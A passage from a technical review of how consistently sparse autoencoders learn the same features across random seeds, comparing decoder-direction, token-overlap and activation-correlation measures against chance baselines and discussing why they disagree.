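The choice of score doesn't explain the whole difference from Paulo and Belrose, however. Their average cosine was 0.72 for pairs on which their two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The matchings agreed on at least 42% of pairs, so the overall average must lie between about 0.49 and 0.72. These averages combine encoder and decoder cosines, so the comparison with 0.80 is rough, but Song and colleagues' runs do seem to agree more. Song and colleagues' narrower dictionaries and tuning for PW-MCC are likely reasons. Training length is not a likely reason, because Paulo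 and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens.

The two groups of results also rank the SAE types differently. Song and colleagues found that TopK had a higher PW-MCC than ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Those two studies compared the types on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE also had many features that were almost never active and had low cosines with their partners, which lowered its average. No study has yet varied the model, the training settings and the score separately, so it is too early to call either type more reproducible in general.

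#### Why TopK could give a unique answer

Song and colleagues support their case for TopK with a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. According to the theorem, two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied set of activations must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features, if two conditions hold. Exactly k features must be active at a time, and no two different codes with k active features can produce the same reconstruction.

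Real SAEs are far from these conditions. The theorem's set of activations has k·C(m, k)² vectors, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ vectors. Real SAEs also reconstruct imperfectly, and Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. Song and colleagues therefore treat their results on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, without a guarantee.

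They also built artificial data from known directions, so they could compare each dictionary with those directions as well as with other runs. When the SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, its average cosine with the true directions was 0.95, but two runs had a PW-MCC of only 0.77. With spare features, several can match one true direction well, and different runs end up with different selections. When the SAE had 80 features for 800 true directions, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. So a low PW-MCC can come from a dictionary that misses most of the true directions, or from one that finds nearly all of them and duplicates some. No one knows the true directions in a language model, so PW-MCC alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases there.

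#### Rare features agree less

PW-MCC gives every feature equal weight, so its value depends on how many features are rare. For one pair of TopK runs, Song and colleagues grouped the matched features by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched features | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
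| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Over 500 million training tokens, a feature in the first row is active between 50 and 1,200 times, so training has few examples from which to learn its direction. But the spread within each row is wide, and frequency is a poor guide to any single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are rarer on average, active at 0.18% of token positions compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relation. Their most frequent features had partners in all eight other runs and their rarest had none, but many features without a good partner were active more often than the average feature shared by all nine runs.

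### What would unrelated directions score?

The simplest null baseline for decoder cosine uses random directions. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The probability that it exceeds t is then roughly e^(−dt²/2), so among F random directions the expected number above t is about F·e^(−dt²/2). Setting this to 1 gives the size of the largest cosine:

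t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, this is √(19.4/768), or 0.16. The approximation is slightly high, and the true average is about 0.14. If the study uses absolute cosines, as PW-MCC does, each direction has two chances to match, so F becomes 2F, which hardly changes the result.

The table applies the formula to the main results, including one from *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which used a stricter threshold.

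| Study | Model and number of features | What the score measures | Result | Best cosine among random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Share with both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% | 0.16 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Share with both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% | 0.08 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Share with decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% | 0.16 |
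| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average absolute decoder cosine | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| *Attribution Graphs* | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Share with absolute decoder cosine above 0.9 | 20% | 0.20 |

All these results are far above what random directions would give. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of 0.7 with any of 16,384 others is below one in 10¹⁰⁰, so random matches add nothing to the shares. They do raise the averages, because a feature without a counterpart still contributes about 0.15. Even the pairs on which Paulo and Belrose's matchings disagreed averaged 0.33, about twice that baseline.

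The chance baseline can be very high when there are few dimensions. One of Song and colleagues' artificial datasets had 16 true directions in eight dimensions. TopK recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63. In eight dimensions, a random direction's best absolute cosine with 16 others is typically about 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat, but ReLU's score may still be no better than chance.

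#### Why random directions are too weak a baseline

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. But a trained model's activations vary more in some directions than others, and an SAE learns directions where they vary. If all the features lay in 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.16. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features concentrate in a region with fewer dimensions, which different runs share. Two such features from different runs therefore tend to have a higher cosine than two random directions, even if they aren't counterparts.

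Features for related but different concepts can be even closer. For example, two pronoun features from one SAE have a cosine of 0.759. Random directions would almost never have a cosine that high, and these two features are related, since both respond to pronouns. But they are not the same feature, so a cosine far above the random baseline isn't enough to show that a feature from one run reappeared in another. The match could be with a feature for a related concept.

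As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has the real model's architecture but has learned nothing. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features collapsed and most features were unstable. The agreement in the real model is therefore unlikely to come from the SAE training procedure or the text itself. The control doesn't show how unrelated features in the real model would score, because a random network's activations are arranged differently.

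*Attribution Graphs* reports another control, which applies the same random rotation to all of one run's directions. This preserves the angles between them but destroys any correspondence with the other run. No combination of up to 32 rotated directions could reproduce any of the other run's decoder directions to the required accuracy, so the angles within a dictionary are not enough to produce a match. But the rotation also moves the directions out of the region where the activations vary, so this control has the same weakness as the one using random directions.

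Other tests of SAE quality can't replace a baseline for direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which the feature directions or the activation patterns stayed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. Two SAEs whose decoders are frozen at independent random values would have decoder cosines at chance level, so features can do well on these tests without agreeing in direction. Similarly, automatic explanations of the random GPT-2's features could score highly, although few of the features were stable.

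### The effect of training budget

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when SAEs train with little compute on stored activations, the reconstruction loss can look converged while decoder similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training increased agreement in direction, but agreement in activations and in effects on the model lagged behind.

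In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found the same delay and measured how long it lasts. Liu derived an exact version of the random baseline, which matched simulated values to within 0.03%, and applied it to SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the average best cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline. On a layer of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training, which removed an apparent limit on the width at which runs could agree.

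These multiples aren't comparable across models because the baseline falls as the number of dimensions grows. In the arithmetic model, which has 128 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would reach only 3.3 times the baseline. The same cosine gives a larger multiple in a model with more dimensions. Reporting the raw cosine next to the baseline avoids this problem.

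Liu also found that agreement can rise for a reason unrelated to what the SAEs have learned. Some training recipes restart features that have stopped being active. With restarts, the average best cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, which would have looked like excellent reproducibility if training had stopped there, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

More training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, reaching about 10% at a billion tokens, and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

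The 20% in the table comes from SAEs on Pythia-70M trained on 200 million activations, far fewer than the 8 billion tokens Paulo and Belrose used. The share rose throughout training, so it is low partly because training stopped early. The threshold of 0.9 also lowers it. A narrower dictionary, with 2,048 features, reached 31% after half as many activations.

The same study varied the amount of distinct data and found that repeating a small sample thousands of times did not make runs agree. When SAEs trained on only 12,288 different activations, repeated about 2,700 times, two runs of the wider dictionary shared, on average, less than one of 16,384 features at a cosine above 0.9, and two runs of the narrower one shared about seven of 2,048.

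Differences in data order also make runs disagree. Two runs on Pythia-70M started from identical weights but saw the training data in different orders. Their overlap fell during training and ended at 30%, compared with 20% for runs with different initial weights. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures don't include this effect. Two research groups that train an SAE independently will usually use different initial weights and a different data order, so their features may agree less than those figures suggest.

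## How much do runs agree when features are compared by tokens and activations?

Runs sometimes agree much more when features are compared by tokens or activations than when they are compared by direction, and sometimes slightly less. The table lists results from four studies that report both kinds of score.

| Study | Comparison | By direction | By tokens or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Readout Prism*, 65,536 features | Different seeds | Cosine 0.31–0.34 | Token overlap 0.21 |
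| *Sparse Readout Prism*, 32,768 features | Different seeds | Cosine 0.52–0.55 | Token overlap 0.24 |
| *PhysSAE* | Different seeds | Cosine 0.27 | Activation correlation 0.81–0.86 |
| Peng and colleagues, two models | Different dictionary sizes | 73% and 69% of features match | 60% and 66% of features match |
| Choi and colleagues, artificial data | Learned and true features | Cosine 0.98 | Activation correlation 0.83 |

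The last two columns can't be compared directly because chance levels differ. In *PhysSAE*'s small networks, random directions would have a matched cosine of 0.26, so 0.27 is hardly better than chance. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, a cosine of 0.31 is about three times what random directions would reach. The studies also paired features differently. Choi and colleagues scored the same pairs on both measures. *PhysSAE* chose partners separately for each measure, as did Peng and colleagues, so a feature may have different partners by direction and by activation.

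### Token groups

*Sparse Readout Prism* comes closest of these studies to directly testing token overlap against decoder cosine. It trains SAEs on Qwen3.5-2B's vectors for possible next tokens, with one vector per token type. Each feature therefore has a single value for each token type, regardless of context, so top tokens describe these features more fully than they describe features trained on activations.

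The main test used 63 pairs of words, such as "bug" and "insect". For each word, the researchers found the features that most favoured it over the other word and pooled those features' top tokens into a group. The groups that two runs produced for the same word had an average Jaccard index of 0.214 in the larger dictionaries and 0.240 in the smaller ones. Equal-sized groups with these scores would share about 35% and 39% of their tokens, respectively. The overlap was well above chance, exceeding the 90th percentile for unrelated words for every pair of words and every pair of runs.

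In the larger dictionaries, a third run recovered 75% of the tokens that two others had agreed on, compared with 72% in the smaller ones. Nearest neighbours among the model's own vectors recovered 49%. If every token had the same 35% chance of reappearing, the third run would have recovered about 35% of the agreed tokens. The tokens must therefore differ in how reliably they reappear, with some appearing in most runs and many in only one.

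Preprocessing can affect agreement as much as the seed does. A dictionary trained with an earlier preprocessing recipe recovered only 36% of the tokens on which at least two of the three newer runs agreed.

The researchers also tested individual features. They sampled 100 features from each of the three pairs of runs and searched the other run's entire dictionary for the feature with the most similar list of 12 top tokens. To estimate chance, they ran the same search for 500 random groups of about equally common tokens. The best match for a random group had a median Jaccard index of 0.059, and 99% of random groups scored below about 0.11. About 89% of the real features scored above that threshold in both sizes of dictionary. The threshold is low, since two lists of 12 tokens pass it if they share only three (3/21 = 0.14).

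One feature from the other run often isn't enough to account for a feature's tokens. Combining up to three recovered a median of 83–90% of the original feature's tokens, compared with 25% for random groups.

Token overlap and decoder direction disagree about some features. In the larger dictionaries, 32 of the 300 sampled features had no token match above chance, but 5 of those 32 had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.5. In the smaller dictionaries, 10 of the 33 features with no token match above chance had such a counterpart.

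The reverse case, a token match without a direction match, must be more common in the larger dictionaries. The average matched cosine is at most 0.34, so no more than 68% of features can reach a cosine of 0.5, and at least 32% fall short. Only 11% lack a token match, so at least a fifth of the features must match by tokens but not by direction.

The choice of thresholds explains much of this imbalance. The token threshold is just above chance, while a cosine of 0.5 is about five times the highest value expected among random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions. A stricter token threshold would produce fewer features that match only by tokens.

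### Written descriptions

Paulo and Belrose published a table that lists descriptions of paired features from two runs and each pair's alignment, a score based on cosine. In a pair with an alignment of 0.75, both descriptions are about percent signs. In pairs with alignments between 0.10 and 0.44, the descriptions are unrelated.

The table is weak evidence that features with low alignment represent different concepts, because Paulo and Belrose chose low-alignment pairs in which one feature had a good explanation and the other a poor one. A poor explanation doesn't describe its feature well, so the two texts can differ even if the features respond to the same things. The selection also excludes any poorly aligned pair with two good, matching descriptions. The table therefore shows what a mismatch can look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often mismatches occur.

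Judgments about the top tokens of the same feature also vary. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, one of the researchers and a language model separately classified features as coherent, ambiguous or about the form of a token (such as its capitalization). They agreed in 82% of 99 cases. Comparing free-form descriptions across runs adds this kind of noise to any real difference between the features.

Two runs can also both have features that are easy to describe without having the same features. Mendoza-Smith had two language models rate the coherence of features from an ordinary SAE and from one whose decoder directions had only 200 nonzero entries out of 512. The average ratings were 3.59 and 3.72 out of 5, each with a standard error of 0.19. But about 60% of the restricted SAE's features had no counterpart in the ordinary SAEs when matched by firing position.

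### Activation patterns

*PhysSAE* reports the widest gap between agreement in decoder direction and agreement in activations. It studies networks that solve physical equations, so activations vary over points in space and time instead of token positions. For each network, it trains 512-feature SAEs from three seeds on a 128-unit layer. After one-to-one matching, the decoder cosines averaged 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for random dictionaries. But each feature had a counterpart in the other seeds whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86 on average. *PhysSAE* concludes that the features' behaviour is reproducible but their directions are not.

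The correlation also needs a chance baseline, which could be high in these networks. The layer's activations vary mainly along three to six directions. In four dimensions, the closest of 512 random directions to any given one is typically only 12 degrees away, a cosine of 0.98. If activations varied equally along those four dimensions, projections onto the two directions would also correlate at 0.98. The SAE's biases and its zeroing of negative values would lower this figure, but unrelated features could still have highly correlated activations. A correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement here than it would be in a language model, where activations vary in many more directions.

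*PhysSAE* also compared features that had the same label. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a wave, it picked the feature in each seed that tracked the quantity best. These features' activations correlated at 0.81 for the heat equation, but only at 0.52 for the Burgers equation, which describes shock waves, and at 0.48 for a network that had failed to learn its equation. Matching each feature to the one with the most similar activations gave higher correlations, 0.82 for Burgers and 0.84 for the failed network. So two features that best track the same quantity can be active in rather different places. Part of the gap may arise because the selection rule ignored the sign of the correlation, so one seed's feature could be active where the quantity is large and the other's where it is small.

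*Sparse Readout Prism* applies both scores to the same pairs of features from a language model. The researchers paired features by decoder direction, projected the model's hidden states onto both directions and correlated the projections. In the larger dictionaries, pairs had an average cosine of 0.31 to 0.34, and their projections correlated at 0.53 to 0.54. In the smaller ones, the cosines were 0.52 to 0.55 and the correlations 0.63 to 0.66. If hidden states varied equally in all directions, each pair's correlation would equal its cosine, so the features are more alike on real inputs than their angles suggest. However, projections leave out the sparsity rule that decides when a feature is active.

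#### When activation agreement is lower

Peng and colleagues found less agreement by activation than by direction. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They called a feature persistent if it had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE trained on the same model. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, 72.6% of Gemini's features and 69.4% of Nemotron's were persistent by decoder cosine. By Pearson correlation of activations over about 89 million texts, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

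The correlation figures may be too low because Peng and colleagues did not compute exact correlations for every pair of features. Doing so over so many texts would have taken a lot of computation, so they used compressed versions of the codes to find 32 candidates for each feature, then computed exact correlations for those and kept the best five. This method misses any good match outside the 32 candidates. The cosine comparison does not have this problem because it covered every pair.

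These results compare dictionaries of different sizes, and the larger ones also had more active features per text. For SAEs that differed only in seed, Peng and colleagues reported cosine similarity but not correlation. For SAEs of equal size trained on different datasets, the two measures gave similar ranges, with 26% to 59% of features matching by cosine and 22% to 61% by correlation.

Agreement by firing position was much lower in Mendoza-Smith's experiments on Pythia-70M. Between two SAEs with different seeds, 68% of features had no match with a firing Jaccard index of at least 0.1. If two features fire equally often, an index of 0.1 means about 18% of each one's activations coincide with the other's.

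Short training probably accounts for part of this. The SAEs trained for 5,000 steps of 256 activations, or 1.28 million activations, drawn repeatedly from 200,000 tokens. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. Another of Mendoza-Smith's results is hard to reconcile with the 68%. When its decoder is unrestricted, the study's new type of SAE is nearly the same as the ordinary reference SAEs, and only 5.8% of its features lacked a match among them. A shared seed or a larger set of reference SAEs could explain the difference, but until someone confirms the reason, 68% is an uncertain estimate of how much firing patterns vary by seed.

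Even so, a comparison between seeds affects how to interpret the study's main result. When each decoder direction had only 7 nonzero entries, 81% to 85% of features lacked a match in the ordinary SAEs. But 68% lack a match when only the seed of an ordinary SAE changes, and the rate is also 68% for the restricted SAE with 50 nonzero entries per direction. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the restriction produces an almost entirely new set of features.

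#### The same pairs scored both ways

Choi and colleagues compared direction and activation on artificial data with known directions and codes. They matched each SAE's features to the true ones by direction, then correlated the codes of the matched pairs. The table shows the averages for standard ReLU SAEs on data in which all true features are equally common.

| Number of true features | Decoder cosine | Code correlation | Code correlation after recomputing codes |
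|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

For the last column, Choi and colleagues kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder's codes with codes optimized separately for each input. In the first row, the directions are almost exactly right, but the encoder's codes have a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Optimizing the codes raises the correlation to 0.975 without changing the decoder cosine.

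Two runs that both do this well could still disagree. If two features' codes each correlate with the true codes at 0.833, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.39 to 1, depending on how much their errors coincide. A near-perfect decoder cosine between two runs therefore doesn't guarantee that their features are interchangeable as detectors.

In the last row, the difference between the cosine of 0.367 and the activation correlation of 0.157 is less meaningful because the two measures have different chance levels. In 768 dimensions, the best cosine among 12,288 random directions is about 0.16, while the activations of unrelated features would correlate at around zero. Both scores are about 0.2 above chance.

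### Agreement on rankings and on individual pairs

Choi and colleagues got the same ranking of SAE types on an image model whether they paired features by direction or by activation. This is good evidence that SAE types that are consistent by one measure tend to be consistent by the other. It is much weaker evidence that the measures agree on individual features, as we can see from an invented example with two SAE types of four features each.

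| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X, by direction | Match | Match | Match | None | 75% |
| Type X, by activation | None | Match | Match | Match | 75% |
| Type Y, by direction | Match | None | None | None | 25% |
| Type Y, by activation | None | None | None | Match | 25% |

The two measures give the same share of matching features for each type, and the share is higher for X than for Y. But they disagree on features 1 and 4 in both types, which is half of all the features. In type Y, no feature matches by both measures.

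Rankings can agree because some changes improve a whole dictionary by every measure. For example, longer training may make both directions and activations more similar across runs on average, but not in the same features. Even when the rankings agree, the size of an improvement can differ between measures. Choi and colleagues' ConSDL method beat the average of six other methods by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations.

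In their artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between seeds correlated strongly with how well an SAE had recovered the ground truth (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes). These correlations compare averages, one for each method in each setting. A method whose runs agree well has therefore usually recovered most of the true features, but a single feature that reappears could still be wrong.

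Mendoza-Smith likewise reports that firing Jaccard and decoder cosine give similar counts of unmatched features for SAEs with unrestricted decoders. The unmatched features themselves could still differ between the two measures.

The total share of features that each measure counts as persistent only loosely limits how often the two measures can disagree. For Gemini, Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of features were persistent by cosine and 59.7% by correlation. Between 32.3% and 59.7% of features must therefore be persistent by both, so the measures disagree on somewhere between 12.9% and 67.7%. For Nemotron, the totals are only three percentage points apart, but the measures could still disagree on anywhere from 3.0% to 64.2% of features. To narrow these ranges, researchers would have to count how many features match by both measures, by only one and by neither.

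## Why do the measures disagree?

A feature's top tokens come from its few strongest activations, but its decoder direction depends on all of them. Suppose training has settled every code and every other feature's direction. Let r(t) be the part of the activation vector at position t that the shared bias and the other features leave unexplained. The unit-length direction that minimizes the reconstruction loss for feature i is then proportional to

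Σ zᵢ(t) r(t)

where the sum runs over all positions. Where the feature is active, r(t) is roughly its own contribution plus noise, so each activation counts roughly in proportion to its squared code. If a feature has a code of 10 at 20 positions and a code of 3 at 980 others, the 20 strongest activations carry 2,000 of the 10,820 units of weight, or 18%. They supply the whole top-20 token list, while the weaker activations supply most of the direction.

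Two features with the same strongest tokens can therefore get different directions, either because their weaker activations differ or because the rest of the dictionary leaves a different remainder r(t). Two features can also get the same direction from different positions, because different sets of positions can produce the same sum.

### Same tokens, different directions

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It described one stable feature as the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and another as references back to earlier information, such as "as described above". If both are strongest on " as", their top token types coincide even though the word has a different function in each phrase and the concepts have little in common. Features for constructions like these are common. Of the accurate descriptions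 of stable features, 32% contained the word "phrase".

Both "as" features come from one run, so they show only that a dictionary can hold several features for one word. Nobody has counted how often a token match between seeds pairs features for different uses of the same word. Context also can't be the whole explanation. The features in *Sparse Readout Prism* don't depend on context, yet at least a fifth of those in the larger dictionaries had a match by tokens but not by direction.

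Even features devoted to the same single word can differ in direction. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* identified features for which one word and its variants fill at least 60% of the top 20 activations. Their decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding, the vector the model uses for that word as input. Suppose two runs each have such a feature for the same word, and the parts of their directions that don't come from the embedding are unrelated. Their decoder cosine would then be 0.67², or 0.45, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7 even though the features agree almost perfectly on tokens. The remaining parts are probably related, since both runs train on the same activations, so 0.45 illustrates how far the directions could differ and isn't an estimate.

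Differences among weaker activations are harder to spot. The news classifier's feature for nuclear weapons, which also responds weakly to international conflict in general, could share its top tokens with a feature for nuclear weapons alone, but the weights in the formula imply that their decoder directions would differ. This mechanism follows from how SAEs train, but none of these studies has compared strong and weak activations separately across seeds, so we don't know how much it contributes to the disagreement.

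A feature's list of top examples can also change when its decoder direction hardly does. Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. One pair of features had a decoder cosine of 0.99, and both were strongly active on "with", but their strongest examples only partly overlapped. Some disagreement between the measures may therefore arise because short lists are unstable, not because the features differ.

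#### Splitting

One dictionary may represent a concept with a single feature while another uses several. The smallest of Bussmann and Leask's SAEs, with 768 features, has a single feature for days of the week. The SAE with 49,152 features has a separate feature for each day, along with some that cover several days. The single feature's direction is close to the mean of the separate features' directions.

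We can work out what this does to decoder cosine. If n specific features all have a cosine of ρ with one another, and the general feature points along their mean, then

cos(general, specific) = √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With seven days, the general feature has a cosine of at least 0.7 with each specific one only if ρ is at least 0.41. If the seven directions were at right angles to each other, the cosine would be 0.38. The token overlap between a list of seven days and a list containing only " Monday" is 1/7, or 0.14, which would pass a threshold set just above chance, such as the roughly 0.11 used in *Sparse Readout Prism*. So a lenient token test can match a general feature with a specific one even when their decoder cosine is below 0.7.

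The specific features can point in nearly unrelated directions. Peng and colleagues looked for features of an embedding model that detect words beginning with "a" or with a pair of letters such as "ab". They found 22 distinct features for 23 prefixes, because "ac" and "ak" shared one. Their median cosine with one another was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. If every pair had exactly the median cosine, a general feature pointing along their mean would have a cosine of 0.43 with each specific feature in the smaller dictionary and 0.23 in the larger one.

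All this evidence comes from changing the width of the dictionary. Runs of equal width are less likely to split concepts differently, though they may still do so if the starting weights affect which concepts get split. *Sparse Readout Prism* found that combining up to three features from another seed recovered most of a feature's top tokens, which is consistent with this kind of splitting. But a few features whose token lists partly overlap with that feature's list would give the same result, even if no general feature had been cleanly split into specific ones.

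### Many ways to divide the same region

Directions can also differ because the activations don't determine them. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it. If the vectors to be reconstructed lie between the two directions in each of several pairs, those pairs can reconstruct them equally well, and which pair a run learns may depend on its starting weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in the geometry of unstable features, those that reappear in at most 5% of the other runs. They measured how many dimensions a set of features fills using its effective rank. Put the features' decoder directions side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, which measure how much the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. With pₖ = σₖ / Σσ, the effective rank is

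ER = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

If the directions extend equally along q axes and not at all along the rest, the effective rank is q. A larger set of features tends to fill more dimensions, so the comparison used sets of equal size. Where a set was too large, its effective rank is the average over 50 random samples of its features. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions.

| Reappearance in other runs | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Effective rank |
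|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable features therefore fill 20–27% fewer dimensions than stable ones. To check whether different runs use the same dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading axes of the unstable features in one run, a, and projected the unstable features of another run, s, onto them. The score is the share of squared length that survives the projection:

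EV(r) = ‖Pₐ(r) Xₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

Here Xₛ is the matrix of run s's unstable directions and Pₐ(r) is the projection onto run a's axes. A random set of r axes would keep about r/768 of the squared length. Axes from another run kept almost as much as the run's own axes, for both unstable and stable features. The unstable directions therefore lie in a subspace that reappears across runs, even though the individual directions do not.

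A second test supports this. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another run. The F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features the classifier finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, hardly fell. The score was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in up to 10% of runs. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labelling every feature as unstable scores only 0.18.

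However, the region is so large that lying in it gives two features very little similarity. With 451 effective dimensions and about 1,600 unstable features per run, the best cosine among random directions would be only about 0.18. The two runs' features could also occupy the same dimensions and still represent different parts of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues present the result as evidence for one mechanism and say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

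Another experiment suggests why the starting weights matter more for some directions. Ordinary reconstruction loss gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little. Gerasimov and colleagues tried losses that give those directions more weight, which could reduce the share of unstable features but made the reconstructions substantially worse.

#### The synthetic model

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with known features to test whether ambiguity within a shared region is enough to make features unstable. The data have 100 true directions in d = 32 dimensions. The first 80 can point anywhere, while the last 20 lie in one plane, a region of rank r = 2. Each data point is the sum of k = 8 true directions with equal weight. They trained TopK SAEs on these data from several seeds.

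The SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly in nearly every run. Features for the 20 directions in the plane matched the true ones less well and reappeared only about 25% of the time. Each data point contains an average of 1.6 directions from the plane, and the sum of two vectors in a plane is also in the plane. Many different pairs have nearly the same sum, so it is hard to tell from the data which directions were added. The same contrast appeared with other values of r and k.

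The researchers could still partly recover the true directions. In data points where exactly one unstable feature was active, they added that feature's direction back to the reconstruction error, which should leave something close to a true direction. They then clustered the results and used the cluster centres as new feature directions, which were much closer to the true ones. The procedure requires knowing how many directions to look for, so it can check the explanation but can't yet repair a real dictionary.

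The synthetic model demonstrates that a shared low-dimensional region can produce unstable features. It is a more extreme case than GPT-2, because the plane has only 6% of the dimensions, while the unstable features in GPT-2 take up about 60%. The observed 25% is also lower than a simple rotation within the plane would give. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and a random direction in a plane has about a 25% chance of being that close to a given one. If the other run had 20 random directions in the plane, the chance that at least one would be close enough is 99.7%. So either each run has very few features in the plane or, more likely, many of the learned features also include components from outside it.

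#### Concepts that vary continuously

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation. SAEs represent a concept most naturally when it is a single direction that can be more or less active. But many concepts, such as colour, temperature and age, take a range of values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such concepts lie along smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds). Days of the week, for example, form a loop. The shape matters to the model's behaviour, since moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" gradually changes the next-token probabilities.

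An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small group of features spans the whole region that contains the manifold, so the same features are active at every point and only their codes change. In tiling, each feature covers one part of the manifold. In tests on artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, SAEs with 512 features captured the manifolds best when about four features were active at a time. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared features, and when more were active, many were redundant at each point and individual features became less specific. On real models, they found that SAEs mix capture and tiling.

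Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why seeds disagree, because many sets of directions span the same region and many tilings cover the same manifold. As an invented example, suppose that a hue circle lies in a plane, with colours spread evenly around it. Two runs each cover the circle with equal tiles, one feature per tile, but the second run's tiles are shifted by half a tile.

| Features per run | Angle between nearest features | Decoder cosine | Firing Jaccard |
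|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 26° | 0.90 | 0.33 |

In both cases, each feature shares half its tile with its partner, so the firing Jaccard is the same. But the directions match easily only with seven features, not with three. A fine tiling could therefore produce features that agree in direction but respond to different inputs. To test whether this happens between seeds, researchers would need to locate the same manifold in two dictionaries and compare where the tiles fall. The example shows only that the idea is consistent with both kinds of disagreement.

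### Same direction, different tokens

Whether a feature is active depends on its encoder row, its bias, the sparsity rule and the whole activation vector, which includes contributions from many other features. Its decoder direction has no effect on this. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* points out that, across layers, two features can jointly activate a third even if each has a low cosine similarity with it.

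*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measured the angle between each feature's encoder row and its decoder direction in several hundred SAEs. The angle was typically between 24 and 50 degrees. Two features from different runs could therefore have identical decoder directions but encoder rows as much as 48 degrees apart if each angle is 24 degrees, or 100 degrees apart if each is 50. The gap should be smaller than this, because encoder rows from runs trained on the same data probably deviate from the decoder direction in similar ways.

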